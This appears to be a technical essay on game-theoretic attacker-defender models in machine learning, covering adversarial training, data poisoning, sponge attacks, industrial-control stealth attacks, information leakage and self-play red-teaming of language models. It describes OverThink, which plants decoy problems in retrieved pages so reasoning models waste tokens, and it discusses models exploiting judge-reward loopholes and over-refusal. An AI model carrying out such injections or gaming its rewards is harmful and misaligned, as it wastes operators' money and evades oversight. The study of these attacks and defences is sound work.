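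On small colour photographs, with only one error that mattered, their trained network was 80.9% accurate, compared with 61.2% for Zhang and Evans's method, and slightly more robust. They also tested it on photographs of skin lesions, counting a missed malignant lesion as ten times as bad as a false alarm. It could guarantee 34% of the cases that mattered, compared with 22% for the best other method. Even before any attack, it recognised only 41% of malignant lesions, which is far too few for a medical test. The costs in this experiment are those of misdiagnosis, and there is no attacker with a reason to cause one.

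*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) assigns a cost to the attacker's changes to the data distribution and calculates a lower bound on any classifier's loss against that attacker. A defender can use the bound as a benchmark, because further training can do little to improve a network whose loss is already close to it.

### An attacker who aims at the wrong target

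Standard adversarial training also has a defect that has nothing to do with money. As in the earlier example with ten classes, its simulated attacker can maximise cross-entropy and still cause no error. A second example from Robey and colleagues shows how this happens. An input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier gives three classes the scores

−x₂, −x₁ and x₁.

The input is (0, −1), so the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a distance of up to 0.8.

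To maximise cross-entropy, the attacker moves straight up to (0, −0.2). The scores become 0.2, 0 and 0, and the classifier is still right. If he moves diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) instead, the scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, and the classifier wrongly chooses the third class. He chooses the first move because its cross-entropy is higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.92. Cross-entropy depends on how the correct class's score compares with all the others together, whereas an error occurs when any single wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

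Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives. The learner solves

minimise over θ E [ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ],

where L is still the cross-entropy, and the attacker chooses δ* to maximise

the largest value of f_k(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) over all wrong classes k,

where f_k is the score of class k. If this maximum is positive, the attack causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed change can. Their algorithm, BETA, searches for the best change separately for each wrong class and keeps the most successful one. The network then trains on that altered input. In practice the searches follow gradients and can miss the true maximum.

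They tested this on CIFAR-10, where standard adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then declines. The table shows accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack.

| | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.7% | 39.9% |
| Training with BETA | 45.7% | 45.4% |

Training with BETA removed almost all of the decline, but stopping standard training at the right moment works about as well. With each network taken at its best point in training, the BETA network was 0.9 points more accurate under BETA's own attack, and the two were practically equal under a stronger gradient attack. Training with BETA also takes much longer, because with ten classes it needs nine searches per image.

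BETA is also useful for testing finished models. On nine of the strongest published networks, it came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, and ran about five times as fast. An existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time did at least as well on all nine. Testers therefore already had a way around the problem, which remained in standard training.

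In Robey and colleagues' game, the attacker tries to maximize classification errors and the learner tries to minimize them. The game is non-zero-sum only because the learner needs a surrogate loss to train on. Neither player's objective includes the gain or loss from each error, so the paper's algorithm, BETA, would give a $10 fraud and a $10,000 fraud the same weight.

The defect also disappears with only two classes, as in fraud detection. Any probability taken from the correct class then goes to the only wrong one, so the change that maximises cross-entropy also gives the attacker his best chance of an error. Kireev and colleagues' simulated attacker can therefore maximise cross-entropy without this problem.

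### Whether to harden the model at all

All these defences can reduce accuracy on normal inputs, and an attacker may not find an attack worthwhile. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* models this as a game in which the defender chooses between an ordinary and a hardened model, and the attacker, who controls some share of the inputs, chooses whether to attack.

If a share ρ of all inputs are attacks, a model's overall accuracy is

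(1 − ρ) × accuracy on normal inputs + ρ × accuracy on attacks.

Let A be the accuracy that the hardened model loses on normal inputs and R the accuracy it gains on attacks. Hardening then pays if

ρ > A/(A + R).

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' networks on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. The hardened network is better overall only if more than about 17% of inputs are attacked. For a later form of adversarial training that needs less computation, the threshold is about 10%. The paper suggests that real attackers may control as little as 1% of inputs, in which case the ordinary model would be better even if they always attacked.

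This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that all errors are equally harmful. If a missed attack does m times as much harm as an error on a normal input, the threshold becomes A/(A + mR). Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate on normal inputs and 5% accurate on attacks, and the hardened model is 87% and 45% accurate, so that A is 8 points and R is 40. The threshold is then 8/48, or about 17%, with m = 1, and 0.4% with m = 50. In the card payment data that Roussillon and Loiseau used, 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, so a model with these accuracies would be worth hardening if a missed fraud did at least about 117 times as much harm as an error on a normal payment.

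By the break-even rule, the earlier fraudster, who gains $100 from a success, spends $20 on each attempt and loses $300 if detected, attacks only if the probability of detection is below 20%. The ordinary model detects 5% of his attacks and the hardened one 45%, so he attacks only the ordinary model. The defender prefers the ordinary model if he never attacks, but prefers the hardened one if he attacks and controls more than 17% of the inputs. Above that share, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

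In equilibrium, both sides randomise. The defender uses the hardened model 37.5% of the time, which makes the average probability of detection exactly 20%. The attacker attacks often enough that one input in six is an attack, which makes both models 80% accurate.

The players in the paper's game move simultaneously, but with the same numbers, the defender could do better by committing to a strategy first. If she announces that she will use the hardened model slightly more than 37.5% of the time, and the attacker believes her, he stops attacking and her accuracy rises from 80% to almost 92%. Using the hardened model every time would also deter him, but her accuracy would then be 87%.

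According to the paper, such mixed equilibria are unlikely in practice because attackers usually lose very little when an attack fails. If the fraudster lost nothing when detected, his break-even probability of detection would rise from 20% to 80%, and he would attack whichever model the defender used. If he controlled 30% of the inputs, she would choose the hardened model, because it would be 74% accurate and the ordinary one 68%.

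## Attacks that aim at something other than a wrong label

Nearly all the attackers so far have profited when a classifier gave the wrong label. Others want to move a forecast to a particular number, run up the victim's computing bill, break a machine or learn a secret. The system's answers may stay correct during these attacks. The same notation works for these attackers if c stands for whatever the defender chooses, such as a forecasting model or an alarm threshold. Whether the game passes the equivalence test depends on the attacker's goal.

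### Steering a forecast

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) studies a trader who tampers with another trader's forecasts. The two agree today on a price for next week's gas. Each wants to forecast the market price well, and each gains if the other's forecast is wrong in a direction that favors their own side of the deal. The victim uses an autoregressive model, which predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last few, and she feeds each forecast back into the model to predict further ahead. The attacker changes the recent values used as the model's input, for example by misreporting how much gas is in storage. Despite the paper's title, he does not change her training data or her model.

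His utility, and the natural one for a forecaster, are

U_A(a, c) = −Σ wᵢ(x̂ᵢ − tᵢ)² − K(a)

U_D(a, c) = −Σ (x̂ᵢ − yᵢ)².

Here x̂ᵢ is the forecast for day i after the attack, tᵢ is the attacker's target for that day, wᵢ is how much he cares about it, and yᵢ is what actually happens. The attack a is a list of changes to past values. Alfeld and colleagues limit these changes in three ways:

- A hacker who fakes visits to a website can add at most β visits a day and cannot remove real ones, so 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ β.
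- A trader with a limited store of gas can add at most β in total, so Σaᵢ ≤ β with every aᵢ ≥ 0.
- A paper mill can raise or lower its own electricity use to mislead a forecaster of demand, but pays for it, so K(a) grows with the square of the changes.

The forecasts are linear in the attacker's changes, so in each case the attacker minimises a quadratic function with linear constraints or none. Standard software finds the best attack.

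In the running example, each forecast is 0.5 times the latest value minus 0.6 times the one before. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the model forecasts 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. Substituting each forecast into the next shows that Friday's forecast equals 0.21 times Monday's value minus 0.475 times Tuesday's. An attacker who can only add to past values can lower Friday's forecast by 0.5 by adding 1.05 to Tuesday's value, but has to add 2.38 to Monday's to raise it by the same amount. Even an attacker without constraints can't reach every target, because there are only two past values to change. He can choose the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday, but those two determine Friday's.

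A similar asymmetry appeared in a test on US natural gas prices from 2014. One attacker wanted the forecast to peak on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted it to dip on those days. Both could only increase past values, up to a fixed total. The first attacker produced both peaks, but the second produced only the dip on the tenth day. He could have produced the other dip if he had been free to change the data without limits.

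This game generally fails the equivalence test. Each side prefers forecasts close to its own target value, so adding a positive multiple of U_A to U_D leaves a term in x̂ᵢ² that can't cancel, and x̂ᵢ depends on both the attacker's data and the defender's model. If the attacker's target is close to the truth, the two sides want almost the same forecast. The game would pass the test with λ = 1 if the attacker instead wanted the forecasts as far from the truth as possible, with every day weighted equally.

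The victim in this study doesn't anticipate the attack. The prediction games with squared losses, for which Wei and colleagues published their solver in 2026, use the same target loss but let the victim commit to a model that accounts for the attack. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) instead extends what the attacker can do. He keeps intervening as the series unfolds, making the smallest changes that keep the forecasts near his target, even if he has to learn the model by observation.

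An attacker can also steer a model by altering its training data. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) distinguishes two versions of this attack on regression models, which predict numbers. In the first, the attacker's utility counts the model's errors only on the cases he cares about, and in the second, the indiscriminate version, it counts errors on all cases. The first can be harder to detect. If a lender's model decides 10,000 applications and the attacker changes one decision, accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a routine accuracy check would almost certainly miss it. The paper's attacks and defences, like most earlier work, cover only the indiscriminate version.

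### Using up the victim's resources

A neural network can take far longer over one input than over another of the same length. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, used this to build inputs that soak up energy and time. Let e(a, c) be the computing cost that attack a causes under the defender's policy c, and let B(c) be her loss when that policy turns away legitimate requests. Then

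U_A(a, c) = e(a, c) − K(a)

U_D(a, c) = −e(a, c) − B(c).

The two add up to −K(a) − B(c), so the game passes the equivalence test with λ = 1. The game can fail the test if the attacker values some kinds of waste more than others. For example, a rival company may gain customers only when the service is slow at busy hours, while the operator pays for electricity at all hours.

Language models are the most exposed to this attack. They process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an unfamiliar word breaks into several. One typing error in "athazagoraphobia" raises its token count from four to seven. Longer outputs also require more computation, because the model runs again for each token it writes. On several translation models, the attack raised energy use and delay about 25- to 30-fold. On image classifiers it raised energy use by only 1–3%, since these networks do nearly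 the same work for every picture. Random characters used up to 13.5 times as much energy as ordinary sentences, so an attacker can achieve part of this effect without searching for effective inputs.

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's commercial translation service. Inputs of 50 characters raised its response time from about a millisecond to as much as six seconds, and some of the translations were thousands of characters long. This 6,000-fold increase is so large in large part because the normal response time was very short, so the results on the researchers' own hardware are probably a better guide.

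A translation of that length is hard to overlook. The attacker in Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, stays hidden by keeping the answers right. Reasoning models write out working before they answer, and companies often hide this working from users but still charge for it by the token. The attacker plants an unrelated problem in a web page or file that the model will read. The model works through the problem at length and then answers the user's real question. His aim is to

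maximise the expected number of reasoning tokens, subject to the answer staying about the same.

The condition is a proxy for the attacker's loss from detection, because users would notice wrong answers but rarely see the reasoning. If detection only ends the waste, the attacker's loss from it is proportional to the defender's gain, and the game still passes the equivalence test.

Kumar and colleagues tested nine models. These are four of the results on factual questions that the models answered with the help of web articles:

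| | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 91% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 84% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 78% | 83% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would see nothing wrong. Coding agents also wrote programs that passed every test with or without the attack, but their reasoning grew by a factor of 1.1 to 2.8 in Claude Code, about 4 in Codex, and 10 to 13 in OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model.

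Newer models did not resist the attack better. Anthropic's Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, though part of the difference may be that Fable 5 reasons more in general. Kumar and colleagues quote a price of $50 per million tokens, so Fable 5's reasoning would cost about 20 cents per question. If AI assistants read a poisoned page 10,000 times, their operators would pay up to $2,000 for the reasoning, while the attacker would only have to edit the page once. The attacker receives none of this money, so the attack is more useful to a rival or saboteur than to a thief.

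Research on these attacks has spread well beyond text. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) surveys them across many types of network. In July 2026, *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) applied them to spiking neural networks, which communicate in pulses, and *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) applied them to robots.

The simplest defence is to limit the resources each request can use. Shumailov and colleagues propose that the defender measure how much ordinary inputs use before she deploys the model, and then stop any request that exceeds a fixed maximum. If she sets the maximum at ten times the average, e(a, c) can't exceed that on any one request, whatever the attacker wants. A lower limit protects her better but cuts off more long, legitimate requests, which is the same trade-off as with any detection threshold. An error message is no use to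 a self-driving car that needs an immediate answer, so the car's system has to cope with the slowest possible case or have a safe fallback, such as slowing to a stop.

For reasoning models, Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the limit from the user's question alone, because the attacker controls the other text. In their tests of existing defences, three filters for malicious prompts flagged nothing. Having a language model rewrite the retrieved text worked better. It kept reasoning to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal amount, whereas the undefended attack raised it about sixfold. Accuracy fell from 60% to 40–50%, though every accuracy in this test is a multiple of ten, so the samples were probably small. The paper calls the existing defences largely ineffective, which seems too harsh on rewriting if the operator is mainly worried about cost.

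### Damage below the alarm threshold

In an industrial control system, sensors report measurements to a controller, which sends commands to pumps, valves and other machinery. An attacker who falsifies the measurements can make the controller send commands that cause damage. Many plants could detect this by using a model of the physical process to predict each measurement and raising an alarm if the reported one differs too much. For example, a tank should fill at a known rate when its valve is open.

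Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, consider an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold. Let D(a) be the physical damage that attack a does if nobody stops it, and suppose each unit costs the defender m. With F for the detection cost and B(c) for the loss from false alarms, the utilities are

U_A(a, c) = (1 − π(a)) D(a) − π(a) F

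U_D(a, c) = −(1 − π(a)) m D(a) − B(c).

If detection only stops the attack, F is zero and the game passes the equivalence test with λ = m. If the attacker also loses something else, such as plant access that took months to gain, the game generally fails the test, as the password-guessing game of Lisý and colleagues does.

The attacker in Urbina and colleagues' work avoids any attack that would raise an alarm, as if F were infinite. For each threshold, he picks the most damaging attack that stays just below it. The detection rate is therefore zero for every detector and threshold, so the defender can't use it to choose among them. She needs to know how much damage an undetected attack can do.

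They propose judging a detector by two numbers: the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, and the average time between false alarms. Raising the detection threshold increases both. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one limits an undetected attacker to a smaller deviation. Time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false-alarm rate. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes if it decides once a second, and about every 17 hours if it decides once a minute.

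By this measure, detectors with a memory do much better. The most common test in earlier work, which Urbina and colleagues call stateless, compares each error r = |y − ŷ| with the threshold τ and then forgets it, where y is the measurement and ŷ the prediction. The stateful alternative keeps a running total S, which changes after each measurement to

max(0, S + r − b),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds τ. The allowance b keeps ordinary noise from building up. Suppose τ is 2 for both tests, b is 0.1, and the detector bases each prediction on the previous (false) reading. Against the stateless test, the attacker can shift the reading by 2 every time, or 200 after 100 readings. Against the stateful one, he can shift it by 2.1 once, but then only by 0.1 at a time, which makes 12 after 100 readings.

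Urbina and colleagues tried this on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a pump adds acid whenever the water is too alkaline. The attacker falsely reports a high pH so that the pump keeps running, and below a pH of 5 the acid damages filters and pipes. A simple linear model with the stateful test had a perfect detection rate against the crude attacks they launched. But an attacker who knew the detector could get the pH below 5 in less than three minutes, even when the detector used a more elaborate linear model. With the most detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes.

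In another stage, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting that the water was rising more slowly than it was. He needed a gap of 0.3 metres between the real level and the reported one. The stateful test kept the gap smaller than that while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The stateless test could prevent the overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many more false alarms.

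The controller also affects what an attacker can achieve. In Urbina and colleagues' simulations of a power grid, the attacker manipulated the machinery instead of the sensors. A controller that responded only to the current error left the grid's frequency permanently off target. One that also responded to the accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60 Hz after a temporary swing. Which controller is safer depends on the harm, because a sudden swing of more than 0.5 Hz can wreck generators, while small lasting deviations may spread through the grid. Neither controller helped against the lasting effects of false sensor readings. An attacker who controls every sensor and every machine can do whatever he likes while reporting exactly the readings the model predicts.

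An attacker can raise some alarms and still go unnoticed. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also describes "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms exactly as often as the detector gives false alarms when there is no attack. An operator who expects a false alarm every three hours has no reason to be suspicious of alarms at that rate. This gives the attacker more freedom than the strict rule in the water plant.

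The defender can reduce that room by randomising, as in the password-guessing game. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021), the defender periodically draws a new average time between false alarms, which sets a new threshold.

### Learning a secret

Some attackers want to learn a secret from the system rather than change its behaviour. For example, an attacker might use a model's answers to infer whether a certain patient's record was in its training data. A simple measure of the danger is the probability that he guesses the secret in one try, but he may benefit from less than that. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, therefore let the modeller choose a gain function g(w, x), the value to the attacker of guess w when the secret is x. It can reward him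 for coming close, for guessing part of the secret or one of its properties, or for succeeding within several tries.

Suppose secret x has probability P(x), and system c produces output y with probability c(y | x) when the secret is x. The attacker sees y and makes the guess with the highest expected gain. Over all outputs, he expects

V(c) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x P(x) c(y | x) g(w, x).

If g is 1 for the exact secret and 0 otherwise, V is the chance of guessing it in one try.

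Two attackers can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a company's result this quarter is a large loss, a small loss, a small profit or a large profit, each with probability 1/4. System 1 reveals a large loss or a large profit, but its output is the same for both small results. System 2 reveals only whether there was a loss or a profit. One attacker sells the exact result to a newspaper, and the other bets on whether the company made a profit. Each gains 1 if he is right:

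| | No output | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who needs the exact result | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Attacker who needs only profit or loss | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

With system 1, the first attacker is certain of the large results and has to guess between the small ones, so he is right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4. With system 2, he always has to guess between two results. The second attacker learns everything he needs from system 2, but with system 1 he has to make a 50/50 guess half the time. The defender therefore has to know which attacker she faces to choose the safer system.

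She can do without that knowledge only in special cases. If someone could turn the output of one system into the output of another, perhaps by adding noise, the second system never gives any attacker more than the first. A system that reveals the exact result is thus at least as bad as both systems in the table, but neither of those two systems' outputs can be turned into the other's. Another option is to use a worst-case measure. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2024) develops a family of these for attackers whose gain depends on the probability of a correct guess.

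Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2017), in *Information Leakage Games*, turn the measure into a payoff. The attacker can now influence the system as well as watch it, so V depends on both choices:

U_A(a, c) = V(a, c) and U_D(a, c) = −V(a, c).

The game is zero-sum by assumption, so it trivially passes the equivalence test. In one example, the defender's secret x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker submits a number a, also 0 or 1, and sees the output of one of two programs. The first tests whether x ≤ a, which reveals the secret only if a is 0. The second tests whether x ≥ a, which reveals it only if a is 1. As in the game with two attacks of equal value, which is much like this one, both players toss a coin, the defender to pick the program and the attacker to pick a. The attacker learns the secret half the time and has to guess otherwise, so he is right with probability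 3/4.

A second example has no counterpart in ordinary game theory. The defender chooses between two programs. One returns the secret bit, flipped or not depending on the attacker's input, and the other returns the opposite bit. An attacker who knows which program is running can work out the secret from the output and his own input, so each program is worth 1 to him. A coin toss between them is worth only 1/2, because an attacker who doesn't know which program ran learns nothing from the output. In the earlier games, a coin toss between two options worth 1 would also be worth 1. The defender knows which program ran, so the output is still useful to her. If she runs the first program with probability p, the attacker guesses correctly with probability max(p, 1 − p).

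Randomising thus helps the defender by making her choice hard to predict and the output hard to interpret. The second effect violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which one is preferred. An attacker prefers a program that always returns the secret bit to one that returns it 90% of the time. But if the defender mixes each evenly with a program that returns the opposite bit, he learns nothing from the first mixture and can guess the bit correctly 55% of the time from the second.

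A saddle point still exists, because the attacker's utility is convex in the defender's probabilities and linear in the attacker's own, which is all that a more general form of von Neumann's theorem requires. But when the two sides value secrets differently, the condition in the equivalence test has to hold for the defender's mixed strategies as well as for her individual choices, because the earlier proof relied on a mixed strategy being worth the average of the choices it combines.

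The result also depends on what the attacker learns later. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) shows that if he can see the defender's choice, ordinary expected utility applies again and the extra benefit of randomising disappears. In a detection game, after an attack, the defender can safely reveal which check she drew. In the example with the flipped bit, revealing her choice afterwards would expose the secret to anyone who had kept the output.

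## What to reward the attacker for when language models are trained against each other

A defender usually has to guess the attacker's utility function, but in the safety training of language models she can write it herself. Several groups now train one model to attack and another to answer safely, and the attacking model learns whatever its reward encourages. The reward has to produce attacks that are useful for training the defending model, but it need not match the utility of any real attacker.

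### Two models and a judge

Each round starts with a plain request s, either harmful or harmless. The attacker model rewrites s as a prompt a. The defender model c reads a, but not s, and writes an answer y. A judge, usually another language model, scores the result, and the scores become the rewards U_A and U_D. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models' parameters to make high-scoring text more likely.

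Training must include harmless requests because a defender that received only harmful ones could get the maximum reward by refusing everything. The attacker therefore disguises harmful requests so that the defender answers them, and makes harmless requests look suspicious so that the defender refuses them. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal and is equivalent to a false alarm.

### A zero-sum reward

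Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present a method called Self-RedTeam, which they first released in June 2025. One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. The objective is

min over attackers of max over defenders of E[ r(a, y) ],

so U_D = r and U_A = −r. An unsafe answer has r = −1, and a safe answer has r between 0 and 1.

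Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. If it answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's reward r would be −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would not be playing a best response, which an equilibrium requires.

The proof assumes that a refusal scores zero because it is safe but low in quality. A model that refuses everything therefore satisfies the theorem and can be part of an equilibrium. If no answer to a harmful request scores higher than a refusal, an attacker that is free to choose its requests can send only harmful ones, and refusing everything is then a best response. Liu and colleagues prevent this in training by drawing half of the requests from a harmless set and penalising refusals of harmless prompts. They also note that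 the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one.

The tests used small open models. With Qwen2.5-14B, the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, fell from 74% to 37%. The same training on a fixed set of prompts lowered it only to 51%. The model still answered 97% of the disguised harmless requests, down from 99%.

Letting the defender adapt also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used its most common tactic in at most 30%.

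### Safe on average or safe every time

A language model samples its answers at random, so it can respond to the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. Wen, He and colleagues (*MAGIC*, 2026) point out that the theorem therefore guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the equilibrium value is 0 and the attacker never uses a certain prompt. The defender could answer that prompt harmfully half the time (−1) and very well the other half (+1). The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to the prompt, and the equilibrium holds even though half of the answers would be harmful.

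Wen and colleagues therefore treat the game as sequential. The attacker moves first, and a subgame perfect equilibrium requires the defender to have a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A best response uses only the answers with the highest reward for that prompt. Because a refusal earns at least 0, every answer the defender might give also earns at least 0 and counts as safe.

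This proof does not use the attacker's reward. The result would hold for an attacker rewarded for making money or provoking nonsense, or for one that sent prompts at random, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a zero-sum reward. The reward matters in practice because a real model does not have a best response to every prompt and learns from the prompts it is trained on, which the attacker chooses.

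These are the rewards that Wen and colleagues used in training:

| Original request | Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmless | Safe, and not a refusal | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker also gains 0.5 if it follows the required output format and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. That term depends only on the attacker's choice, so the game passes the equivalence test with λ = 1. Self-RedTeam adds a similar term for keeping the meaning of the original request, and the game still passes the test.

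### Paying for gibberish

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to zero-sum rewards. Their method, AdvGame, dates from December 2025 and trains the attacker and defender as separate models. The defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by engaging with the user and offering safe, related information instead of a bare refusal. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a compliant answer nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues expect this to be too easy for the attacker, so the defender would get little practice against convincingly disguised requests.

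Their instructions to the judge show how this could happen. On a scale from 0 to 10 for deflection, an unreadable answer and a direct answer to the request both belong in the band from 0 to 2. With invented scores, the possible outcomes for a harmful request are:

| Answer | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Full compliance | 0 | 0 | 9 |
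| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker earns as much when the defender produces gibberish as when it fully complies. AdvGame instead swaps the defender's two criteria to reward the attacker. The attacker earns a reward for compliance with harmful requests and deflection of harmless ones, so it gains nothing from gibberish. The attacker's and defender's rewards no longer add up to a constant, and the game generally fails the equivalence test.

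The objection is about training, which ends well before the zero-sum game reaches an exact equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the defender would have learned to produce neither gibberish nor harmful answers.

It also applies less to Self-RedTeam than to a zero-sum version of AdvGame. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC score harm and refusal, not deflection. If their judges label gibberish as safe and not a refusal, then with MAGIC's numbers the attacker gets −0.5 when a harmful request produces gibberish, which is 1 more than for a refusal but 2 less than for a harmful answer. When a harmless request produces gibberish, the attacker gets no more than for an ordinary helpful answer. The attacker still has some incentive to provoke gibberish, but a much weaker one.

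A zero-sum reward need not encourage the attacker to elicit gibberish. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), the judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 by how well it serves the user's harmful intent and how serious the violation is. The attacker's reward rises with this score and the defender's falls. Gibberish doesn't serve the harmful intent, so it should score low and count as a success for the defender. This removes the attacker's incentive to elicit it, though training on this score alone would not teach the defender to write sensible answers.

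*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure. A judge scores the answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for matching the request's intent, for harmful content and for detail. The attacker receives this score and the defender receives 1 minus the score. A separate reward for helpfulness on harmless requests discourages the defender from refusing everything.

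### Keeping the attacker on the subject

An attacker could also earn its reward by changing the request. If it turned a harmless question into a harmful one, the defender would be right to deflect it, but the attacker would be rewarded as if it had caused an over-refusal. AdvGame has a judge check whether each prompt keeps the meaning of the original request. Prompts that fail the check always lose to prompts that pass, as if their reward were minus infinity.

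In Self-RedTeam, preserving a prompt's original intent only adds a fixed bonus to the attacker's reward, which the attacker may give up for a larger gain elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of its prompts that preserved the original intent fell to about 60%.

*CHASE* (2026) warns that adding together separate rewards for getting past the defender and for keeping the intent invites this kind of exploitation. It multiplies them instead, so any refusal brings the reward to zero. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds terms for meaning and variety, and also rewards attacks that work on other models. These additions depend on the attack and not on the defender in training, so they don't by themselves make the game fail the equivalence test.

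Models also find other loopholes. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward if it answers an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, because such answers could confuse the judge. They also cancel part of the attacker's reward when it answers the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt for the defender.

### What AdvGame achieved

Paulus and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The HarmBench and WildJailbreak tests used disguised harmful requests prepared in advance, while the adaptive attack adjusted its prompts to the model being tested.

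| | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Harmful answers, adaptive attack | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Plain harmless requests answered | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
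| Quality of open-ended answers (Arena-Hard) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

AdvGame made the model much safer and, on most tests, no less useful, but the trained model refused about one in eighteen disguised harmless requests that the original model had answered.

The results on Llama 3.1-8B were less favourable. HarmBench attacks succeeded 7.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% against the original model and 14.9% against Self-RedTeam, but the model answered only 70% of disguised harmless requests, down from 99%. Self-RedTeam answered 73%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama attacker was too weak to write a wide enough range of suspicious-looking harmless prompts.

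AdvGame also did no better than Self-RedTeam against an attack that uses unreadable strings of characters. On the Qwen model, this attack succeeded 25% of the time against AdvGame and 23% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's objective would suggest this result, because it penalizes each player for text that the player's original version would have been unlikely to write. For the attacker, this penalty works like an attack cost. It keeps the prompts readable, so the defender never trains against unreadable ones.

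### Was it the reward?

Besides the attacker's reward, AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in using separate models for the two roles, a different judge and a different training algorithm. The judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each alone, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. A running average of each model's recent versions generates the training text. Paulus and colleagues removed some of these features one at a time, again on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

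| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker that never learns to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each answer alone | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Training algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |

None of these versions changes only the attacker's reward. Running AdvGame with the defender's preferences inverted for the attacker would settle the matter.

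The attacker in the second row learns only to produce prompts in the right format and gets no reward for misleading the defender, yet the HarmBench figure hardly changes. The choice between two attack rewards is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall from 16.8% to 4.7%. It is still possible, because a bad reward could be worse than none if it fills the training data with attempts to provoke gibberish. Training the attacker matters more on WildJailbreak, where harmful answers double without it.

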